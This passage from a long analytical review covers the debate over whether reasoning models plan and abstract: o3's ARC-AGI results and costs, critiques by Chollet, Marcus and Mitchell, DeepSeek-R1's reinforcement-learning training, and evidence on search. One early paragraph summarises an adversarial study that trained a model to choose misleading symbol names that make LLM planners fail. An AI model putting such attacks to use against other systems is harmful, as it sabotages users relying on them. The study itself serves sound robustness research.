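That paper's comparison with conventional planners is less impressive, since the planners had only 60 seconds per problem and most of the problems were built to split into independent parts. Even the claim that Gemini tracked the theoretical optimum almost perfectly needs qualification, because on one set of tasks it found a valid plan for about 58% and a shortest plan for only 21%.

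### Where planning still breaks down

Deliberately misleading names may be harder for a planner than random strings. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to choose names that would mislead a planner, rewarding it whenever the resulting plan failed. A conventional program confirmed that every task was still solvable. On Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 solved 89% of problems with the usual names, 56% with random English words and 33% with the misleading names. On a simple task of fetching a key and opening a door, its success rate fell from 83% to 14%. OpenAI's o4-mini fell further on that task, from 93% to 16%, although the small model had been trained only against a DeepSeek model.

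When the researchers asked R1 to guess what the misleading names stood for, it was usually right, and it planned well once they rewrote the task with its guesses. GPT-4, by contrast, had gained little from being given the translation. R1 could both decode the names and plan, but it often failed to decode them unless asked. The attack shows that familiar words still strongly influenced reasoning models from 2025. It is weak evidence about typical performance, because the names were chosen to make the models fail, and Obadinma and Zhu did not test the Gemini models that handled random strings best.

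Other studies find that models struggle when a plan has to satisfy many conditions at once. In *PlanningBench* (2026), a separate test from PlanBench, GPT-5.4 met 92% of the individual requirements on average but met all of them on only 63% of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 53%. A plan that breaks one rule in twelve usually doesn't work. This is close to Kambhampati's old distinction between knowing about plans and producing one that works, except that models now produce working plans most of the time.

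Unsolvable problems have proved harder for the models. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on five kinds of problem, with several ways of prompting them and organising their work. The best arrangement solved 78% of the solvable tasks when the model wrote its whole plan in advance, but only 40% when the model acted step by step, mostly without checking the current state before each move. Across the experiments, the models recognised unsolvable tasks less than 10% of the time. The figure for o1-preview was 27%, but on different tasks, so the two are not directly comparable.

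Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, suggest why this weakness might persist while others fade. They gave small open models 1,040 questions about planning. Some asked whether an action was possible now or what it would change, and others asked whether some situation could ever be reached. The pattern of right and wrong answers fitted two separate abilities better than one. In their statistical model, the chance of a right answer is

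P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the difficulty of the question for each, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the two factors multiply, strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability, which concerns single actions, but hardly moved the second, which concerns what is reachable. None of the models had more than 27 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the largest ones.

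To recognise that a problem is impossible, a solver has to establish that no sequence of actions reaches the goal. The plan checker in the LLM-Modulo loop doesn't help with this, because a valid plan may still exist however many of the model's proposals it rejects.

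## December 2024: o3's ARC-AGI-1 score and Chollet's explanation

On 20 December 2024, three months after o1, OpenAI announced o3, and ARC Prize presented the new model's scores at the same event. Kambhampati's group had responded to o1 by placing it in a new category and listing its remaining faults. Chollet was much warmer about o3. In ARC Prize's report on the test, he called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, an ability he had denied to language models in June. He also explained how he thought o3 did this, and that explanation determined how much of his earlier view he had to give up.

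### The test

ARC Prize tested o3 on the 100 semi-private tasks, which it holds back for testing commercial models, and the 400 public evaluation tasks. At OpenAI's direction, it ran o3 at two levels of computation, which differed in the number of samples per task. A sample is one complete attempt, in which the model reads the puzzle, writes a chain of thought and gives an answer. As Mitchell understood the procedure, the samples were independent and OpenAI returned the most common answer.

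| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Tokens in total | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | not given |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | not given |

On the semi-private set, the token totals work out to about 56,000 per sample at both compute levels. The high-compute run was essentially the low-compute run repeated 170 times, and it scored 12 points higher.

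A score on 100 tasks has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, which hardly matters for a jump of this size. *OpenAI's o3*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, lists earlier scores of 5% for GPT-4o and 21% for o1-preview.

Programs built specially for ARC came closer to o3's score. ARC Prize had just finished its 2024 contest on the machine-learning competition site Kaggle, where entries had to run within 12 hours and without internet access. The best eligible entry scored 53.5%, but Chollet reported that a large ensemble, which pooled the answers of many of these low-compute entries, could reach 81% on the fully private set. Those 100 tasks were not the ones o3 was tested on, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Still, the result shows that ARC-AGI-1 was already becoming solvable with low-compute methods, and Chollet wrote that the test was "saturating".

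OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 tasks. ARC Prize had no version trained without those tasks to compare it with.

Even with 1,024 samples, o3 failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some that people find easy. Simon Willison, a programmer, reproduced one of these tasks on his blog and thought the solution was obvious: draw lines between the single blue squares and turn any rectangle that a line crosses blue.

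### What it cost

OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize estimated the cost from other models' prices, and it revised the estimate twice.

| Estimate made in | Price used | Per task, 6 samples | Per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | provisional | $20 | about $3,000 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | $200 | about $30,000 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | $26 | $4,560 |

Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, explained the first revision in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. He thought o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, was a closer match for the computation o3 used. ARC Prize's technical paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives $20,000 for the larger run, while the press reported $30,000. The assumed price per million tokens went from about $60 to about $600 and then to $80, but the number of tokens never changed.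 One line of ARC Prize's published table still seems to use the March price. It gives $167 per task for six samples on the public set, but the latest price would make it about $22.

ARC Prize put the 75.7% result at the top of its public leaderboard because the run had cost less than the $10,000 limit. At the revised March price, the same run would have cost about $20,000, which is over the limit.

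By every estimate, o3 cost more per task than the roughly $5 ARC Prize had paid people. Chollet expected the price of such performance to fall dramatically within months or years, and it did. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at a cost that OpenAI put at roughly 390 times less than o3-preview's, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*.

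### The o3 that customers got

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and confirmed that it was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested, which is now called o3-preview. The released o3 scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium effort, where it returned no answer to seven tasks. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off the leaderboard because the model tended to return answers to easier tasks first.

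ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists several differences between the two versions. The released model could take in images, had less computation available while answering, and had further training for use as a chat product. OpenAI also said that it had not trained this version directly on ARC tasks, though the model had probably come across some of them on the web. With so many changes, nobody can say how much each contributed to the drop from 76% to 53%. Still, 53% is about ten times GPT-4o's score, and OpenAI had not deliberately prepared the model for the test.

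### Chollet's account of how o3 worked

Chollet built on his earlier description of a language model as a store of small programs. He argued that the store gives a model more than enough knowledge, but that a truly new task also requires the ability to recombine stored programs into a new one. "LLMs have long lacked this feature," he wrote, adding that the o series "fixes that".

Chollet then proposed that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought while answering, abandons unpromising ones, and uses some kind of evaluator model to decide which to pursue. In his view, a chain of thought can serve as a program written in ordinary language, such as "find the coloured cell, then fill the whole grid with its colour", which the model executes by following it.

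He compared this to the Monte Carlo tree search in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games. AlphaZero explores a branching tree of possible moves. It follows a promising line, extends it by a move, and has a neural network estimate how good the new position is. It then uses that estimate to update its ratings of the moves that led there, so that later explorations favour the better moves. In Chollet's account of o3, the tree is made of reasoning steps instead of moves.

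Chollet had little direct evidence for this mechanism. ARC Prize had seen o3's answers, its failures, and how many tokens and minutes it used. He could reasonably infer from these that o3 solved puzzles it had not seen before and that earlier models could not. The search and the evaluator were guesses, as he acknowledged at first, writing that "we can only speculate" about the specifics and that an evaluator "presumably" guided the search. He dropped these qualifications by the end of the report, concluding that o3 had overcome the old limitation through natural-language program search. He called its performance "a clear confirmation" that such search is powerful, but the score could not confirm the mechanism because he had proposed it to explain the score.

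Chollet offered one observation in support of his explanation, writing that a single task could take tens of millions of tokens because the search has to explore an enormous number of paths. But the high total seems to come from repeated attempts. The larger run used about 57 million tokens per task, which is 1,024 attempts of about 56,000 tokens each. o3 may have searched within each attempt, but one long chain of thought can also use 56,000 tokens.

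Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who was also speculating, thought that o1 and o3 might be just "the forward passes from one language model", meaning ordinary token-by-token generation.

### Two reservations, a slogan and a forecast

Chollet had long recommended program search guided by deep learning as the best path to AGI, but he said o3 differed in two ways from the approach he had in mind.

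In Chollet's own design the programs are code, so a computer can run them to check whether they work. In the puzzle where one coloured cell spreads over the whole grid, 1 0 / 0 0 becomes 1 1 / 1 1. If a search program tries "copy the coloured cell downwards", it gets 1 0 / 1 0 and can reject that rule with certainty. o3's programs are sentences, so Chollet argued that another model has to judge them and may judge wrongly on unfamiliar material. This is a fair point about reliability, although a model can also apply its rule to the demonstrations in words, which is a fallible version of the same check.

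Chollet's other reservation was that o3 could not learn to generate and evaluate its programs on its own, the way AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. He wrote that it depended on chains of thought written by people and labelled by experts. He stated this as fact, though OpenAI had not said so. A month later, DeepSeek published a training method that put the claim to the test.

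Chollet also wrote that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything", since nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more computation. In machine learning, "architecture" usually means the arrangement of a network's parts, and outsiders did not know whether OpenAI had changed that. Kambhampati's group later accepted that training for reasoning leaves the architecture unchanged. Chollet may have meant the design of the whole system, including what it does while answering. Even so, "proves" is too strong. The results fit his narrower claim that training a bigger model on more data, the approach of 2019 to 2023, was not enough, but they do not show whether the improvement came from a search procedure or a new kind of training.

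Finally, Chollet said early data suggested that ARC-AGI-2, the harder test he was preparing, might hold o3 below 30% even at high compute, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. When the test appeared in March 2025, The Decoder reported that o3 scored 4% at low compute, at about $200 per task. The released version of o3 scored below 3%. These results are only indirect evidence about the high-compute version, but they give little reason to think his forecast was wrong.

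### Marcus on training data and demonstrations

Marcus replied the next day in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo*. He called the best results impressive but described the event as a carefully curated demonstration. OpenAI had chosen what to show, and no outsider except ARC Prize had tested the model. Nearly everything shown was mathematics, code or puzzles, where a developer can generate huge numbers of practice problems in advance, so Marcus thought success there was little evidence of ability on open-ended problems. He saw no sign that o3 had overcome the weakness outside the training distribution that he had been describing since the 1990s. He added that OpenAI would have called a truly robust model GPT-5. This is a poor argument, since companies choose product names for many reasons.

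Marcus's follow-up, *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, focused on the 300 training tasks. A person can attempt ARC after seeing a handful of examples, but o3 had trained on hundreds, which OpenAI's video had not made clear. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added to the confusion by saying the company had not "targeted" the test. Marcus also complained that OpenAI's and Chollet's graphs left out other groups' work, including results from an MIT laboratory that fell about halfway between o1 and o3. He agreed with a fellow scientist, Adan Becerra, that the most informative experiment would have been to test o3 without the ARC training, and Chollet publicly agreed too.

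The rules allowed the training, as Marcus acknowledged. ARC Prize publishes the training set for developers and says it is meant to teach the core knowledge that the puzzles assume (ARC Prize, 2025). The held-back tasks have different rules from the training tasks, so o3 could not have solved them by repeating solutions it had seen. The Kaggle entries had also been trained on ARC tasks, often on many artificial variations of them.

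A post on the forum LessWrong, *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, objects that people had to decide to train o3 on these puzzles. It argues that if a general intelligence needs countless unfamiliar skills as hard as ARC, a system that requires special training for each one does not qualify. A reader replied that progress in machine learning nearly always involves new data and a modified method, so nobody should single out o3's result for a caveat.

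Both have a point because they are discussing different comparisons. Comparing o3 with GPT-4o without mentioning the ARC training makes the gain from reasoning look larger than anyone had shown it to be. The released o3's score of 53% is the closest substitute for the missing experiment, and it suggests that the training was not the main cause of the advance over GPT-4o, though it may have added a good deal.

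### Mitchell on computation and the purpose of ARC

In her first response, *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Mitchell returned to what had attracted her to ARC. A solver was supposed to work out each puzzle's rule from a few demonstrations, with little or no training on ARC puzzles and ideally without much computation. The best entries in the 2024 contest had already departed from all these expectations. They used language models that were trained on enlarged collections of ARC tasks, retrained on variations of each test puzzle, and used to generate many candidate answers. Mitchell was surprised that such methods worked so well, and a little disappointed.

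o3 seemed to her to violate the assumption about computation most clearly. She had written on the social network Bluesky that "solving these tasks by brute-force compute defeats the original purpose". In the essay she took back the term "brute force", because a trained model generates each chain of thought intelligently, and she suggested "heuristic search" instead.

The objection applies mainly to the 1,024-sample run. With six samples, o3 still scored 75.7% and took little over a minute per task. Under Chollet's formal definition of intelligence, a system does not count as less intelligent for using more computation, and Mitchell noted that he had mentioned computational economy only as something that "we might want". Chollet moved towards her position after o3, and ARC Prize began to require a cost figure alongside every score.

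Mitchell cared more about whether o3 solved the puzzles by grasping the ideas behind them. She recalled a neural network that had learned to play the video game Breakout very well. When researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the network's performance collapsed, apparently because it had learned which action to take for each arrangement of pixels and had no concept of a paddle. To find out whether o3 had a similar weakness, she proposed testing models on variations of a task, on variations of a concept, and on the same concepts outside ARC. She also wanted a private test set of more than 100 tasks.

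This standard predates o3. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) applied it to GPT-4 with the ConceptARC puzzles.

### Did the models find the intended rule?

Mitchell and seven co-authors then carried out part of that programme in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025). They gave all 480 ConceptARC puzzles to the released o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. For each puzzle, the models had to produce the output grid and state the rule in words. They presented the puzzles both as text, with numbers for colours, and as images, and varied the reasoning effort and whether the models could run Python code.

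The researchers sorted the stated rules into three classes. An intended rule captures the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, an unintended rule fits every demonstration but relies on something else, and a wrong rule does not fit the demonstrations. In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. Claude stated this rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. Gemini's rule fits the demonstrations only by coincidence, since the colour numbers are arbitrary, and it gave a wrong answer on the test grid.

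For comparison, the team had rules from participants in an earlier ConceptARC study. The table shows results for text puzzles at medium effort with Python available. The last four columns break down only the correct grids.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
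| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The human score is lower than the 91% in Mitchell's 2023 comparison, probably because only first attempts count. o3 matched people on accuracy, but about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure rises to 9% without the rules that the team could not classify.

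Multiplying the columns makes the gap look smaller. o3 got both the grid and the intended rule on about 55% of the puzzles, compared with about 67% for people, if their unclassified rules were like the rest. This difference is real, but much smaller than the one between people and GPT-4o, which produced the right grid for only 15% of the puzzles.

The shortcuts also led o3 to wrong answers. In 52% of the cases where its grid was wrong, its rule fit all the demonstrations in an unintended way. These cases are stronger evidence for Mitchell's concern than correct answers reached through unintended rules, since one could defend those rules as merely unusual.

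When the puzzles were presented as images, accuracy fell sharply, and the models now stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. o3 stated the rule for 40% of the puzzles and produced the right grid for 29%, while Gemini managed 24% and 6%. The models often understood the rule but misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. A critic who relied only on grid accuracy on the image puzzles would therefore have underestimated them.

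The study has several limits, most of which Beger and colleagues discuss. Sorting the rules into classes takes judgement, and pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of a test sample. A model may not have used its stated rule to reach its answer, although o3's rule matched its grid 98% of the time. The team ran the models three times on 48 of the puzzles, and the rule fell into the same class every time in only slightly more than half the cases. People saw pictures while the models read numbers, and nobody has checked whether people who had to read numbers would take the same shortcuts. The team also did not try high reasoning effort or test o3-preview.

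An appendix reports a test of a newer model, GPT-5.2, at medium effort. The team replaced the digits in the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?", which does not change the puzzles' logic. Over two runs, the model's scores fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. Like the results with Kambhampati's renamed blocks, this drop suggests that the model had partly adapted to the usual notation. But the model kept more than four fifths of its score, which it could not have done if it had only memorised the notation.

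Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, came closer to the test on variations that Mitchell had wanted. They generated 1,600 new puzzles on the 16 ConceptARC concepts, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids, and gave them to open-weight models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. A solver who knew every rule but slipped on one grid in 20 would get all ten right on only 60% of the puzzles, but slips at that rate cannot explain a score as low as 23%. The models averaged 54% on the original puzzles and 31% on the new ones, possibly because the originals had been public since 2023 and had ended up in training data.

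Mondorf and colleagues also looked inside the models and found some of the structure Mitchell had asked about. In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that require the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, had similar internal representations even when the grids looked different. This similarity corresponded more closely to the operation than to ConceptARC's own concepts, such as "inside and outside". The researchers have not shown that the model uses these representations to solve the puzzles. They had no human results on the new set and did not test the strongest commercial models, so their figures do not measure the current gap between people and AI.

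### How far Chollet changed his mind

In June 2024, Chollet doubted that a language model would reach 80% on ARC within a year. o3-preview passed that mark in six months. On the day of the announcement, he called the result surprising and wrote that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". Few of the other critics conceded as much. He did not mention his earlier doubt, but he also did not defend it by citing the condition he had set in June, which ruled out training on vast numbers of artificial ARC tasks. The 300 public tasks are far too few to break that condition, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether it had used more.

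Chollet's statement that o3 was not AGI was consistent with what he had told Patel in June, before the result, that solving ARC would be a huge milestone but still fall short of AGI. In a remark that Willison recorded in early January 2025, Chollet wrote that people did not appreciate how simple ARC-AGI-1 was, and that passing it showed only "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to deal with unfamiliar situations rather than apply memorised skills. He added that a pass revealed rather little about how intelligent a system was. This remark is harder to reconcile with his June view, because he had lowered his estimate of what the same test proved soon after a model did well on it.

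The larger difficulty is that Chollet credited o3's success to the approach he had recommended for years. Before o3, he held that language models fetch programs and that handling novelty takes program search. He still held both views after o3 because he classified it as a program search, so a system he had not expected became support for his approach. The classification may have been correct, and he named two respects in which o3 departed from his design, so he was not simply claiming it as his own. But the classification depended on a mechanism he had guessed at. Without that mechanism, o3 would have been a language model that adapted to new tasks, which he had said such models could not do.

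Chollet's forecast about ARC-AGI-2 could have proved wrong, but it did not test his guess about how o3 worked. Someone who thought, like Lambert, that o3 was an ordinary language model with better training could have made the same forecast. A better test would use another implication of Chollet's account, that a model writing a single chain of thought, with no search or evaluator, should still struggle with novel puzzles.

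## January 2025: DeepSeek-R1 and whether reasoning models search

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1 and R1-Zero, for anyone to download, and explained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) how it had trained them. A month earlier, Chollet had explained o3's success as a search through many possible chains of thought, guided by a model that judged them, but nobody outside OpenAI could inspect o3 to check. R1 came close to o1-preview on planning problems with no separate search procedure. It is an autoregressive transformer, the standard type of network for language models. Outsiders could now see how far a model gets by writing a single chain of thought from beginning to end.

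### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

R1-Zero had the simpler training of the two. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. Developers usually go on to fine-tune such a model on worked examples, but DeepSeek suspected that imitating people would limit what the model could discover, so it went straight to reinforcement learning. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions in fields such as mathematics, programming and logic. Each question went through the same cycle:

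1. The model writes 16 responses. It picks tokens at random according to its own probabilities, so the responses differ. A template tells it to reason first and answer afterwards.
2. A program rewards each response whose final answer matches the known result or, for programming questions, passes the tests. It adds a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the proper markers. It ignores what the reasoning says.
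3. The training software compares each reward with the other 15 for the same question. The result is the response's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in responses with a positive advantage become more probable and the tokens in the others less probable. It limits the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting far from a recent version of itself.

If the rewards are r₁ to r₁₆, the advantage of response i is

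Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that four responses are right and earn 1, and twelve are wrong and earn 0, leaving the reward for format aside. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right response then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Other results give other values:

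| Right responses out of 16 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 16 | no signal | no signal |

A single correct response to a hard question therefore changes the model more than one of many correct responses to an easy one. But if all 16 responses fail, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question.

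DeepSeek had introduced this method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1 came out. Older algorithms train a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well a response will turn out. This method uses the group's average reward instead. DeepSeek also chose not to use a neural network to assign rewards for reasoning tasks, because models trained that way tend to learn to exploit its errors. So R1-Zero had no evaluator model of the kind Chollet described, even during training.

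On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model increasingly went back over its own work. At one point it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in more stages, starting with several thousand conversational examples and continuing with further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The examples did not help with mathematics. An early version of R1 trained on them scored 59% on AIME, and more reinforcement learning brought the score back up to 74%.

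### What would count as search

People in this debate used "search" for different procedures. In AlphaZero-style tree search, the software uses an evaluator's scores to choose which unfinished line to extend next. Sampling several complete attempts and taking the most common answer is cruder, because no attempt influences another. A model can also try one idea, detect that it fails and try another within a single chain of thought, without any outside procedure.

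R1-Zero works through each problem in a single chain of thought, writing more when the problem is harder. *DeepSeek-R1* contrasts this with majority voting and Monte Carlo tree search. DeepSeek tried tree search during development but abandoned it, because text offers vastly more possible continuations than a board game does and the team could not train a good enough evaluator to guide the search.

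Chollet was not alone in guessing that OpenAI had made it work. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a plan for reproducing o1 that appeared in the same month as his analysis, treated search as one of four main components, and tree search as one way of doing it. But the plan also counted "sequential revisions", in which a model repeatedly corrects its own answer, as search, and by that definition R1-Zero searches too. Chollet had described a more specific kind of search, with many paths and a separate judge.

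### ARC Prize's results for R1-Zero

ARC Prize tested both DeepSeek models on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and published the scores on 29 January in *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025). The table gives ARC Prize's results and its descriptions of how each system worked, which were guesses for the OpenAI models.

| System | Score | Human-labelled examples | Search | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
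|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 14% | no | no | 11,000 | $0.11 |
| R1 | 15.8% | yes | no | 6,000 | $0.06 |
| o1, low effort | 20.5% | yes | no | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, medium effort | 31% | yes | no | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| o1, high effort | 35% | yes | no | 22,000 | $1.31 |
| o3-preview, low compute | 75.7% | yes | search and sampling | 335,000 | $20 |
| o3-preview, high compute | 87.5% | yes | search and sampling | 57 million | $3,400 |

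R1-Zero scored almost as well as R1 without any labelled examples, and its reasoning on the puzzles was mostly coherent. ARC Prize, Chollet's own organisation, concluded that accurate reasoning does not require human labels in fields where a program can check the answers. This undercut one of Chollet's two reservations about o3, its supposed dependence on chains of thought written and labelled by people. ARC Prize published this conclusion within six weeks of his analysis, and it now described its earlier account of o1 and o3 as speculation.

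The result does not show how OpenAI trained o3. OpenAI may well have used human-written chains, whether or not it needed them. R1-Zero's own training was free of human examples only in its last stage. Its base model, V3-Base, had already been trained on an enormous amount of human reasoning, and DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

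ARC Prize still thought that labelled examples were necessary for reasoning across a broad range of subjects. DeepSeek's figures only partly support this. R1-Zero did better than R1 on graduate-level science questions (76% against 72%) and much worse at following detailed instructions (47% against 83%). But R1 also had extra reinforcement learning on general requests, so its improvement at following instructions did not come from labelled examples alone.

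The table is also hard to reconcile with Chollet's account. If o3 needed a search guided by an evaluator to handle new puzzles, a model without one should have struggled. R1 did struggle, although it scored three times as high as GPT-4o. But o1, which ARC Prize itself listed as having no search, reached 35%, seven times GPT-4o's score. Chollet had written that the whole o series fixed language models' inability to recombine what they know. If o1 managed that with a single chain of thought, search was not what fixed it and could at most explain the step from o1 to o3.

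That step was large, but it had other possible causes. OpenAI had given o3 much more reinforcement learning than o1, included 300 ARC tasks in its training, let it write longer chains of thought and pooled several answers. Mike Bober-Irizar, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's news roundup *o3 oh my*, suggested that grid size also mattered. Earlier models had done worse on larger grids, which people find no harder than small ones. When Bober-Irizar's team enlarged the puzzles without changing their solutions, o1-mini solved 80% fewer of them. Part of o3's advantage may therefore have been its ability to keep track of a large grid written out as digits.

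### Whether o3 searched

On the day OpenAI announced o3, its researcher Nat McAleese wrote that o1 was the first large reasoning model and was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning. He added that o3 came from scaling up that training. *o3 oh my* quotes his thread at length. Denny Zhou, who led work on reasoning at Google DeepMind, posted the same day that the beauty of reasoning in language models was that the thought process came from autoregressive generation, not search. He called combining search with the reinforcement learning methods of the time a "dead end", according to a VentureBeat report reposted as Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*.

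McAleese's statement is the best direct evidence about o1, since he worked on these models. It is weaker evidence about o3-preview's ARC scores, because a model trained by reinforcement learning can still run inside a larger procedure. Zhou's post is weak evidence of what OpenAI had built, because he worked for a competitor and was describing an approach he favoured.

In *LLM Reasoning*, his slides for a Stanford lecture, Zhou (2025) gave the example of making 2025 from the numbers 1 to 10, using each once and only addition and multiplication. A classic search program would try huge numbers of combinations. Google's Gemini 2.0 wrote in its chain of thought that 2025 is 45 squared, then tried to make two factors of 45. It answered (10 × 4 + 5) × (9 × 3 + 8 + 7 + 2 + 1). The arithmetic is correct and the idea is clever, but the answer leaves out the 6. A program that checked each candidate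 against the rules would have rejected it. The example illustrates both Zhou's claim that a single chain can contain real insight and Chollet's remaining reservation that nothing guarantees a solution worked out in words is correct.

O3's use of tens of millions of tokens per puzzle, which Chollet had taken as a sign of search, does not show whether the model searched. Its attempts averaged about 56,000 tokens in both runs (335,000 / 6 and 57 million / 1,024), so the extra computation went into more attempts, not longer ones. Nathan Lambert made almost the same calculation in Interconnects on the day of the announcement. At about $5,000 per puzzle and $60 per million tokens, o3 would have written some 80 million tokens per answer, far more than any model could produce in one chain. He thought this was why people suspected search. But divided among 1,024 attempts, the number of tokens was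 quite ordinary. He expected that OpenAI had taken the most common answer, as it had done when it reported o1's results with 64 samples. He saw no evidence "other than hearsay" that it had added tree search.

The match holds only for the 100 semi-private tasks. On the 400 public tasks, the published totals come to about 46,000 tokens per attempt in the smaller run and 23,000 in the larger one. Nothing obvious explains why the same model would write half as much per attempt on the same puzzles, so one of those totals may be wrong. Still, the figures don't show longer attempts in the larger run for either set of tasks.

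The token count is compatible with several methods. The 56,000 tokens could come from one long chain or from a dozen short branches that the software compared and pruned. The timing gives slight reason to suspect branches. The smaller run took 1.3 minutes per puzzle, and a single chain would have to run at over 700 tokens per second to finish in that time, several times the usual speed of OpenAI's public models. But the 1.3 minutes could equally be an average over puzzles that ran in parallel, in which case it can't be used to work out the speed of one chain. OpenAI might also have used an evaluator to choose among finished attempts, or used search during training to find good solutions and then taught the model to write them out directly.

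OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025) compares two models on the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. A version of o1 generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, and software that OpenAI's engineers had designed for the contest grouped the programs and chose which to submit. An early version of o3 did better with 1,000 programs per problem and a much simpler way of choosing. It had also learned to write a slow but reliable brute-force program and compare the output with that of its fast solution, a step no one had designed.

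This fits neither side's description neatly. OpenAI sampled many outputs and selected among them, so it did more than run the model once. But as training improved, the elaborate procedure outside the model became unnecessary, and the model did the checking in its chain of thought. The same example weakens Chollet's point about execution. In programming at least, a language model can check its work by running code if its developer gives it the tools.

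o3 may use tree search, but there is little evidence that it does. R1 shows that the general ability Chollet wanted to explain does not require tree search.

### Sanfilippo's charge that critics changed the terms

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, wrote in a February 2025 post on his blog, antirez, that people who had called language models a fundamentally flawed route to reasoning were starting to "shuffle the deck" by claiming that o1 and R1 had succeeded because they were not just language models. Sanfilippo replied that R1 contains no explicit symbolic reasoning and predicts the next token in exactly the way these people had criticised. He assumed that the same was true of o1 and o3, though he could not check. He wrote that it was normal to be wrong but unacceptable to change the terminology in order to have been right.

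He also argued that most of the ability was already there after pretraining. R1-Zero needed no worked examples, and in the s1 experiment, about 1,000 examples were enough to get a pretrained model to reason at length. This claim is stronger than the one about architecture because it implies that the critics were wrong even about pretraining, the part of their case that reasoning models had not seemed to contradict.

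Sanfilippo named nobody, but Kambhampati's group partly fits his description. It had placed o1 in a separate class, although by April 2025 it granted that the architecture was the same. Chollet also partly fits. He admitted that o3 surprised him, but he also wrote that it had overcome a limitation of "the LLM paradigm" by a mechanism he had guessed at. The name "large reasoning model" is not evidence of bad faith, since McAleese had used it for o1 in a sentence that also called o1 a language model.

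The best reply to Sanfilippo is that systems with the same architecture can differ greatly in ability. Training raised one network's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% without changing its structure, and o1's ARC score rose from 20.5% to 35% when it generated about three times as much text.

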